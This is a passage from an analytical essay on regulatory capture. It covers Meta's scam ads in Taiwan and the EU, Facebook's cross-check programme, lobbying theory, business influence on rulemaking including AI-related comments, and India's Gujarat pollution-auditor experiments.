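The other measures included an AI system that scans ads on Meta's platforms, a website where citizens report scams, and partnerships with companies. The figures can therefore all be correct. If verification removes 290 of 1,000 scam ads, the other measures have to remove about 94% of the remaining 710 to bring the total down to 40, which would mean that most of the fall came from them. But the figures cover different kinds of ads, and each side has reason to prefer its own, since the ministry wants to show that its law worked and Meta wants to avoid such laws elsewhere.

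Taiwan has continued to fine Meta, though the amounts are small for a company of its size. In 2025, it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. In August 2026, it imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each, one over the labelling of AI-generated images of people and the other over the handling of scam ads. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Opposition legislators say the government is too lenient, because fines average only NT$31,000 a case and nine in ten scam ads come from Meta's platforms, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*.

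### Where did the blocked ads go?

Meta lost little money by complying in Taiwan, because it showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries.

An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries at once, and Meta's software divides the ads among them. A scammer might spend $100 a day, split equally among Taiwan and four other countries. When Taiwan requires verification and the scammer refuses, the software stops showing the ads there and shows them more often in the other four. Each of those countries then gets $25 of scam ads a day instead of $20, and Meta still earns $100.

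In March 2025, Meta staff wrote about the company's experiments that revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move too. They concluded that Meta would only be relocating scams unless it enforced verification globally. The falls measured in Taiwan therefore overstate the global benefit, though nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

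The rerouting makes a national rule cheaper to obey, so Meta has less reason to resist one in a small market. It also leaves governments in other countries with more scam ads to deal with. Staff prepared briefing notes warning Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that regulators in those countries were likely to crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

### What happened after the documents became public?

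In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it was expanding verification so that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. If Meta meets this target, it will have done voluntarily much of what it once considered too expensive. However, because the target is based on revenue rather than the number of advertisers, thousands of small scammers could fit into the remaining 10%. The effect on scams therefore depends largely on how well Meta can distinguish scammers from low-risk businesses.

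In August 2026, Poland's digital affairs minister asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million over scam ads (Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026)). On December 3, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), users in the EU had seen millions of scam ads billions of times, and Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy.

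If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be more than $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in penalties Meta had expected. The Commission may well impose a much smaller fine, and Meta can still respond to the findings.

Meta "firmly" rejected them and pointed out that it had removed 159 million scam ads in a year, ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports. However, a platform removes more ads both when it tries harder and when scammers submit more. A better measure would be the share of ads people see that are scams, which no platform publishes, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Meta also says that user reports of scams fell by half in a year. But its own staff estimated in 2023 that it ignored or wrongly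 rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, so some users may have stopped reporting scams.

### Commitments that platforms dropped before anyone could audit them

Platforms can also escape a rule by leaving a voluntary code before it becomes binding. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation started in 2018 as a voluntary agreement. A stronger version in 2022 had 44 commitments on subjects such as political advertising, fact-checking and data access for researchers, and each company signed up to those it considered relevant to its services. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023.

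In February 2025, the Commission and the national regulators agreed to make the code an official code of conduct under the DSA from July 1. Signing remained voluntary, but the DSA requires large platforms to pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they keep the commitments they have made under such codes. Breaking a commitment, which previously had almost no consequences, could now lead to a bad audit.

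Companies revised their lists of commitments before the change. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, found that the large platforms had dropped almost a third of their 2022 commitments, and that support for fact-checking was among the areas most affected. Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments. It said that adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos was not appropriate or effective for its services.

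The code let each platform choose what to promise, so a platform could weaken it by sending a letter to Brussels, without having to persuade anyone. The public may not have lost much, however. Researchers had long complained that platforms carried out many of the commitments poorly or not at all, and a short list that an auditor checks could be worth more than a long one that nobody carries out. Companies that drop a commitment also still have a general duty under the DSA to assess and reduce risks, although it is much vaguer than a specific promise to work with fact-checkers.

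### Users whom Facebook treated differently

In the second layer, Meta is the overseer. Most people who post on Facebook have no influence over its rules, so they comply, leave or look for loopholes. Scammers have exploited such loopholes. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that 77% of them broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

Meta applies its rules differently to some users because they are so valuable to it. According to documents Reuters saw, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Ads placed through Meta's largest Chinese agencies also stayed up after its software flagged them, until an employee had time to review them.

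Facebook had long done something similar for celebrities and politicians. When its software or a moderator decided that a post broke the rules, Facebook deleted it, unless the user was on a special list. Posts by users on the list went to a further review, called cross-check, and usually stayed up in the meantime. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2021 that the list had included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In 2019, a football star posted nude pictures of a woman without her consent, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down. Facebook publicly claimed to apply the same standards to everyone, but an internal review that year concluded that it did not.

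Meta had good reason to give some posts a second look. It was making about 100 million moderation decisions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. A mistake about a head of state or a journalist in a war zone affects far more people than one about a holiday photo. This supports a quick review of important posts, but Facebook often left them up for days.

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It concluded that the programme was "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns", although Meta had told the board that it served the company's human rights commitments. Reviews took more than five days on average, so a post that broke the rules could reach most of its audience before Meta removed it. Meta accepted 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least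 in part. It agreed, for example, to do more to limit the spread of seriously harmful posts during review, but refused to label protected users' accounts publicly.

Not all of the 5.8 million users on Facebook's cross-check list had shaped its rules. Many probably did not know they were on the list, so they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement for capture, that the overseen party intended the change and acted to get it. Facebook built cross-check mainly to avoid embarrassing itself and angering people it needed. A user with enough followers could therefore change how the rules applied to them without any effort.

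Politicians also benefited from an exemption in the text of the rules. Facebook may leave up a post that breaks them if it considers the post newsworthy and thinks its public value outweighs the harm. Accounts of the exemption's origin differ. Facebook announced it in October 2016, a few weeks after an outcry over its removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. By this account, the exemption corrected a rule that was too crude to distinguish a historic photograph from child abuse. But The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the idea went back to a 2015 debate over a post in which Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for banning Muslims from entering the United States. Some employees thought the post broke the rule against hate speech, and executives looked for a way to leave it up.

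Both accounts may be true, since one exemption can solve two problems. In 2019 Facebook widened the exemption by announcing that it would treat politicians' posts as newsworthy by default. It dropped this presumption in June 2021, after the Oversight Board reviewed its suspension of Trump and asked the company to clarify how the exemption worked. In the following year Meta used the exemption 68 times, including 13 times for posts by politicians. That is very few for a platform with billions of users, so cross-check probably protected prominent users far more often than the written exemption did.

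### Why did Meta loosen its rules in January 2025?

On January 7, 2025, thirteen days before Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced its largest change to moderation in years. It made three main changes:

- In the United States, it would replace professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.
- It would use software to search for serious violations, such as terrorism, child abuse and fraud, but would generally wait for a user's complaint before acting on lesser ones.
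- It would remove restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. The new policy on hateful conduct allowed users, for example, to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.

Many critics thought Meta was giving in to political pressure. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when asked whether Meta had changed its rules because of his threats, he answered, "Probably." His incoming government would also have power over antitrust cases against Meta and trade policy towards countries that regulate it. Zuckerberg described the election as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech, and said he would work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. Meta had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and later that January it agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts.

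On this reading, the two layers of oversight were no longer independent. Politicians who post on Facebook have to follow Meta's rules, but those in government can also regulate Meta. They can get the rules changed by offering only to leave the company alone.

Meta said it was correcting excessive removal, and estimated that one or two of every ten posts it had removed in December 2024 may not have broken its rules. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. In August 2024, Zuckerberg told a congressional committee that Biden administration officials had pressed Meta for months to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes, and that he regretted not having resisted more openly. If political pressure had helped make the old rules too strict, loosening them could be a correction even if new pressure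 in the other direction explained the timing.

The two readings fit some changes better than others. Using less software to catch minor violations is a sensible response to a high rate of mistakes, and it applies to every political camp. Allowing users to call gay people mentally ill does not correct enforcement mistakes, because it changes what counts as a violation. One can defend that change on free speech grounds, but Meta picked the subjects on which the incoming president had campaigned. It looks more like a concession, or at least like a decision Meta would not have made that month if the other candidate had won.

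The way Meta made the decision also suggests that it was not a careful correction. In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. The board asked Meta to examine those effects, especially in countries with a history of violence.

Meta reported that mistakes in enforcement in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% of the content people viewed to 0.07–0.08%. The fall in mistakes may not mean that enforcement became more accurate, because a platform can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts. If Meta used to remove 1,000 posts a day and 150 of those removals were wrong, removing 500 with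 the same accuracy leaves 75 wrong removals. Meta also counts mistakes against its current rules, so removing the same post could be correct in December and a mistake in February.

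## When is changing the rule the right outcome, and how can one tell?

Companies that want a rule changed are sometimes right, as KPMG seems to have been about roof repairs in the Treasury's first draft of the corporate minimum tax. An overseer who refuses every such request will keep bad rules along with good ones, but granting them all will soon leave no rules worth enforcing.

### The case for letting companies help write rules

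A factory's owner knows what a filter costs and how long the furnace must stand idle while workers fit it, but an official would have to ask. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather all the scattered, changing information they would need to write detailed rules well. The problem is worst with new technology, because they have to guess how it will develop. Their mistakes also last, because revising a rule in the United States has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it. It is therefore better to hear about a mistake while the rule is still a draft.

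Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm, than on special rules for technology, because the largest companies are likely to shape any special rules. Dickinson does not conclude that companies should help write them. But an agency that has to write a rule anyway has good reason to consult the people who will have to follow it.

A model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty supports this. In the model, as Moss and Carpenter summarise it in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, an agency in a complex field needs specialised information from the industry even if it cares only about the public interest, so its decisions may seem to favour the industry. The public may still be better off than if the agency had banned the activity or left it unregulated.

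There is also a democratic argument, which holds even if companies have no special knowledge. Unelected officials write rules that bind people who had no vote on them. American agencies must therefore generally publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. The factory's owner has a claim to be heard because the limit could close the furnace, and so do the people downwind, who breathe the soot. This argument supports hearing everybody, but it doesn't justify giving anyone a veto or meeting privately with one side.

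One weakness of the argument from knowledge is that companies choose what to reveal. Tai (2019) studied three American cases, involving the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a 1984 law on hazardous waste. When the starting position was further from what the industry wanted, the industry supplied more information, and the final policy was also further from its wishes. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but a company probably has little reason to volunteer what it knows about a draft it likes.

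### Lobbying as help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. If they changed legislators' minds with money or arguments, we would expect them to concentrate on opponents and the undecided. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this pattern by treating lobbying as a gift of labour. Legislators care about more subjects than they have time for, so lobbyists give them research, draft amendments, speeches and estimates of how colleagues will vote. This help lets legislators do more of what they already wanted.

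Suppose a legislator's office spends half its staff time on air pollution, and a lobbyist provides research that saves the office 20 hours. If the office divides its time as before, 10 of those hours go to air pollution. An office that spends only 10% of its time on air pollution would put just 2 of the 20 hours toward it. The lobbyist therefore gains the most by helping the most committed ally.

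Usually, though, the lobbyist's material is useless until somebody in the office works with it. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, which requires the recipient to contribute too. Suppose the office spends 50 hours on air pollution and 50 on everything else. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends on air pollution, the office may move 10 hours there from other subjects. Air pollution then gets 120 hours, 60 from the office and 60 from the lobbyist, while everything else gets 40.

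Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly affect how hard their allies work fits the earlier finding that donations change few votes in Congress. But they allow that before a close public vote, it makes sense for lobbyists to try to persuade undecided legislators.

On this account lobbying is fairly innocent, because nobody sells a vote and a public interest group with no money for campaigns can get access if its research is useful. But Hall and Deardorff point out that research and lobbyists cost money, and business groups have much more of it. In the example, the 10 hours came from subjects that may matter to voters who have no lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff conclude that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised".

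Hall and Miler extend the theory to legislators who challenge an agency's decisions, as Senator Hatch did when the IRS hired outside lawyers for the Microsoft audit. Legislators often lack the time and expertise for such challenges, and lobbyists can provide both. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns to pressure agencies, found that coalitions succeed more often when more members of Congress support them, and that members disproportionately support coalitions led by business.

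### When only one side can keep up

Companies can also give an agency more information than anyone else can check. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens in American rulemaking. An agency must consider every comment, and nobody has to keep their comments short or clear. Companies send letters, technical reports and legal arguments, and petition for changes after the agency has published the rule. If they file 6,000 pages about a chemical, someone reading 100 pages a day needs 60 working days to read them all. A trade association can pay for that, but a local group with two employees will probably give up, leaving only the agency's overworked staff to check the industry's figures.

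Wagner calls this *information capture*, meaning gaining control over a rule through the excessive use of information. A participant can win by exhausting opponents without convincing anybody. Every page may be accurate, and the companies may not intend the result, since each may simply be trying to be thorough. After a certain point, more information can leave fewer people able to find the mistakes, contrary to the argument from knowledge, which assumes that more information leads to better rules.

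The best-known evidence that business dominates comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 and the almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, business interests sent more than 57% of these comments and public interest groups sent 6%.

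These results fit Wagner's theory, but they would also make sense if businesses simply made better arguments. A company that gets a safety margin removed and one that gets an arithmetic error corrected both count as influencing the rule. To tell them apart, someone would have to judge whether each change improved the rule.

Later studies disagree about how much business influences rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that agencies had sent to the White House's Office of Management and Budget for review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar said in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Alexander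 Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups but rejected them, which Love thinks they do to protect their rules in court.

### Who brings evidence on AI regulation?

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), a study of what commenters tell American agencies about AI, cites Love's results. It also cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If AI companies were winning influence through better information, one might expect their comments to contain the most evidence.

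Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 proposed rules and requests for information at 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. Most of the short comments came from individuals. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested the model against more than 4,800 passages they had marked by hand. They compared comments of equal length to avoid rewarding commenters merely for writing more.

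| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

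Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, as an earlier study had found of the food industry. About half of business comments cited the business's own work, but that share was not reliably different from other groups' shares. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all such citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

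Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let AI companies capture regulators through information. I think this is right about citations, but it does not refute Wagner. They compared comments of equal length, so they did not measure whether companies overwhelm agencies by volume. They also left out reports attached to comments, which may contain much of the volume. A company's own test results or cost estimates, which are what an agency most needs from it, may also need no citation. AI companies can also meet officials and lobby Congress.

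The study cannot show whether any of this evidence influenced the agencies, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. It also calls civil society organisations "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources, but it did not record what the comments argued for. An organisation can cite a law, a news article and ten research papers that all support its own side.

Still, the results weaken one argument for deferring to AI companies. If an agency trusts them because they know the most, it should ask them to put more of what they know in writing, where others can check it.

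### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss propose that anyone who claims an industry has captured a rule should do three things:

- Offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. They call such an account "defeasible".
- Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

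They accept that this high standard will miss some real cases. A motive alone proves little, because an industry almost always has one.

Proving that the industry caused the change is usually the hardest part. Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that we can observe lobbying but not influence, because identifying influence requires knowing what the regulator would have done otherwise. The Minerals Management Service, which supervised offshore drilling when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, illustrates the difficulty. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, sees the oil spill as an apparently clear case of capture, because the agency failed badly and the companies had considerable influence over it. But Moss and Carpenter cite research by Christopher Carrigan showing that voters and legislators also pushed the agency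 in the industry's direction, and that Congress had given it aims that could conflict.

People also disagree about what is in the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. This works fairly well for the Treasury's notices on the minimum tax, because one can compare them with the statute, but it doesn't work when companies shape the statute itself. By this measure, the 2004 tax holiday was in the public interest simply because Congress voted for it.

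*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that nobody has found an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definition contains a value judgement. This is a serious problem for broad questions, such as how much tax companies should pay, but less serious for narrow technical rules. People who disagree about how clean cars should be can still agree that an official emissions figure should be close to what a car actually emits.

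In Wagner's theory, companies can overwhelm an agency without meaning to. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because their definition requires intent, but the public is just as badly off. Intent matters when deciding whether to blame the industry. To judge whether a rule change was right, we only need to ask whether the new rule serves its purpose better than the old one did. A selfish request can lead to a better rule, and Coglianese notes that an industry's influence may merely offset a regulator's tendency to impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

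### Plug-in hybrids and early radio

The EU's plan to delay correcting the official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids is one of the better documented cases. We can take the public interest here to be that official figures are close to real emissions. Fuel-meter data, for example, could justify the delay on that basis if they showed that hybrids with a range of 80 kilometres or more run on electricity as often as the present formula assumes. Existing data suggest that hybrids on average do so less often, so the delay would move policy away from the public interest and towards what carmakers had openly asked for.

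That meets most of the standard, but it does not show why the European Commission changed its mind between June and November 2026, so capture is plausible but unproven. The Commission's meeting records and internal drafts from those months might show whether carmakers persuaded it or whether it was responding to governments worried about job losses.

It would be harder still to show that carmakers have captured EU emissions policy as a whole. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture means that an industry diverts regulation "consistently or repeatedly", but the EU has also tightened its rules, for example by lowering the road-test allowance in 2022. The delay may still be bad policy even if it isn't evidence of capture.

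Even famous American cases have a similar gap in the evidence. Carpenter and Moss think the now-abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry into the market, comes closest to meeting their standard. Critics argued that its rules harmed the public, and a Justice Department official told Congress in 1975 that regulatory agencies, including this one, generally favoured the companies they regulated. Yet Carpenter and Moss say proof that the airlines' own actions caused this "remains elusive".

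The evidence of capture is far thinner for the Federal Radio Commission, which refused in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture because a narrow band limited competition with existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign in the historical record that broadcasters had put improper pressure on the commission. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. To show capture, a historian would need letters or testimony in which broadcasters pressed the commission to keep competitors out, and some reason to think listeners had misjudged their own interests.

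## Which features of oversight make rules harder for the overseen to change?

Governments gave way to companies in most, but not all, of the tax, emissions and advertising cases. The table compares the conditions in eight of them.

| What companies wanted to change or avoid | Who could decide | Who measured | Who could object | Penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US tax on foreign profits, 2004 | Congress | Companies, subject to IRS audit | Members of Congress | None while profits stayed abroad | A one-time rate of at most 5.25% |
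| IRS audit powers, 2019 | Congress | The IRS | Members of Congress | Unpaid tax, interest and penalties | Milder limits than companies had asked for |
| US corporate minimum tax, 2025–2026 | Treasury and IRS | Companies, subject to IRS audit | Congress, but hardly anyone in court | Unpaid tax, interest and penalties | Five notices, most of which eased the tax |
| EU road limit for diesel cars, 2015 | A committee of national experts | Carmakers and national authorities | The Parliament and the Council; three cities sued | No approval for the model | 168 mg/km, when the Commission had proposed 128 |
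| EU formula for plug-in hybrids, 2026 | The same committee | Laboratories, with fuel meters as a check | The Parliament and member states | €95 per excess gram for each car | Delay proposed, vote due on December 8 |
| Advertiser verification in Japan | The national government | Officials searching Meta's own database | Legislators | None | Voluntary measures |
| Advertiser verification in Hong Kong | Financial regulators, within limited powers | Unclear | Unclear | None | A voluntary charter |
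| Advertiser verification in Taiwan | Legislature and regulators | The government, with its own scanner and citizens' reports | Citizens could report ads | $180,000 per unverified scam ad | Meta verified its advertisers |

Eight cases can suggest why some rules held, but they cannot prove it. Taiwan and Japan differed in their penalties and methods of measurement, among other things, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. The cases also overrepresent companies' successes. Most became well documented because a company got something it wanted, whereas an official who quietly turns a lobbyist away leaves little record. A randomised experiment provides better evidence on one of the features, independent measurement.

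### An experiment with independent auditors

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while taking the readings properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping readings and making up the numbers.

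Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

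- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

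Toward the end of the second year, engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor inventing a number would naturally choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

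Across all pollutants, about 29 of every 100 readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they faced the new incentives, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, but the researchers had reason to think these readings were genuine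 because those plants had long records of violations.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so their separate contributions can't be measured from the experiment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and even when engineers do repeat them, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business if plants choose their own auditors. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus started, which is some separate evidence that it had an effect.

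The plants in this experiment never got the pollution limits changed, and under the old system they hardly needed to, because choosing their own auditors made a strict limit harmless to them. Assigning auditors at random removes that option but doesn't stop a plant from lobbying for a looser limit, and accurate readings may give it more reason to try. Good measurement can achieve little by itself; the European Commission, for example, proposed to keep a formula for plug-in hybrids that fuel meters had shown to be wrong.

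### What survived of the Gujarat reform

The board adopted parts of the new system across Gujarat in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020).

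But by 2019 the board had not introduced the repeat readings, and its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves instead, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, could not get a reason from any official, but suggests that a lack of money or staff, or resistance from existing auditors, may explain it. Assigning auditors by software costs little once the software exists, while repeating readings requires engineers and laboratories every year. If the researchers are right that the changes depend on one another, Gujarat lost much of what made the reform work by keeping the software assignment without the repeat readings.

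India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Its *Other important issues* (2022) reported that auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or continuous monitors. It also criticized the audit reports because they were not public and most did not calculate plants' total emissions. The CAG concluded that the purpose of the scheme was "defeated".

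The mismatches don't show that auditors had gone back to lying, because the national auditor gave neither their size nor their direction, and two honest readings on different days can differ. Its 26 reports also came from power stations, refineries and other industrial units, many of them large, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. Still, the audit gives no reason to conclude that the regulator now had reliable figures. The state also abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018. The board took about two pollution samples a year per industrial permit in 2007–2008, and fewer than one by 2019–2020. Any plant that wanted weaker enforcement got it, though nothing in the audit suggests that industry asked for the cuts.

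In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) added random assignment of auditors to national rules, a decade after Gujarat had adopted it. The same rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also let companies commission audits themselves, and it is unclear how this fits with random assignment. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's generally prevails. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two law students object that officials could therefore overrule any audit, and that nothing requires the reports to be published. A factory that cannot choose its auditor might still be able to persuade the official to overrule the audit.

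### What independence costs

An honest outsider may still not know where to look, as the same research team found in a second experiment in Gujarat, with 960 plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the team more than doubled the number of inspections at 481 of them. It assigned the extra visits at random to keep inspectors from favouring some plants.

Compliance rose only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to how the board normally chose which plants to inspect. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Although the board's officials had poor information about pollution, the researchers used a model fitted to the data to estimate that the inspections those officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number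 of random ones.

The two experiments are compatible, because the first randomised who checked a plant and the second randomised which plants inspectors visited. An overseer can assign auditors at random and still send its own inspectors to the plants it suspects.

Even random assignment of auditors has a drawback where the work is complicated. A new auditor may need months to understand a bank's accounts, and yearly reassignment would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, but these also give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly. Regulators who rotate their own staff to prevent corruption face the same problem. Reiss (2012) points out that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and argues that whether a close relationship serves the public should be settled empirically, case by case.

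### Statutes, guidance and the cost of locking a rule in

Companies seem to find guidance easier to change than statutes. Business groups mostly stopped trying to repeal the corporate minimum tax once the Treasury began easing it through notices. In Europe, the legal limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams, but a committee of experts allowed cars to emit 168 on the road.

A rule is harder to weaken when several independent bodies must agree to the change. Suppose a weaker rule is worth 1,000 to a company and a campaign for it costs 200. If the company has a 50% chance of persuading the one agency that decides, the campaign brings in 500 on average, so the company will run it. If three bodies must all agree, and the company has an independent 50% chance with each, its chance of success falls to one in eight. The campaign then brings in 125 on average, which is less than it costs, so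 the company won't run it. The protection is much weaker if the same party controls all three bodies, because a company that persuades one has probably persuaded the others.

Congress nevertheless passed both the 2004 tax holiday and the 2019 limits on the IRS, each as part of a larger bill that many legislators wanted for other reasons. A statute is usually hard to change, but it is much easier when Congress is already advancing a bill on the subject. Once a company has won a change to a statute, the same obstacles make that change hard to reverse.

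A statute can also give someone else the power to weaken it, as the US Clean Air Act does by letting the president exempt plants.

The obstacles that stop a company from weakening a rule also stop others from improving it. In the calculation above, a regulator who has found an error in the rule needs the same three agreements and has the same one in eight chance of getting them. Gujarat's audits are a real example, because a court had created them. When a dye manufacturers' association asked the High Court to scrap the audits, the court refused and told the board to make proper use of the reports, according to CAIN India. An agency under pressure from the same industry might have given in. But when the board's leaders approved random assignment in 2012, they also needed the court's permission, which took three years to arrive. The court's protection therefore also preserved a version of the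 audits that produced false readings.

One way to reduce this trade-off is to write future corrections into the rule. The EU did this in 2022, when it scheduled the second correction of the plug-in hybrid formula. The formula would become more accurate if nobody acted, so carmakers had to win a public decision to stop it. Without the schedule, they would only have had to keep the Commission from proposing a correction, which is easier and less visible. The schedule may still fail, because the committee that votes on the delay can override it. If only the Parliament and the Council could suspend the schedule, it would have been harder to stop, but an error in it would also have been harder to fix.

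### A third party with a right to sue

A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can benefit from trust. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) illustrates this with the political scientist John Scholz's example of an agency that wants a factory to remove sulphur from its smoke.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory cooperates | 100 tons removed, costing the factory $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
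| Factory evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the agency and the factory cooperate, the factory removes more sulphur for less money than if they fight. Each is tempted to take advantage of the other, but they can keep cooperating for many years if the agency gets strict when the factory evades the rules and forgives it once it cooperates again.

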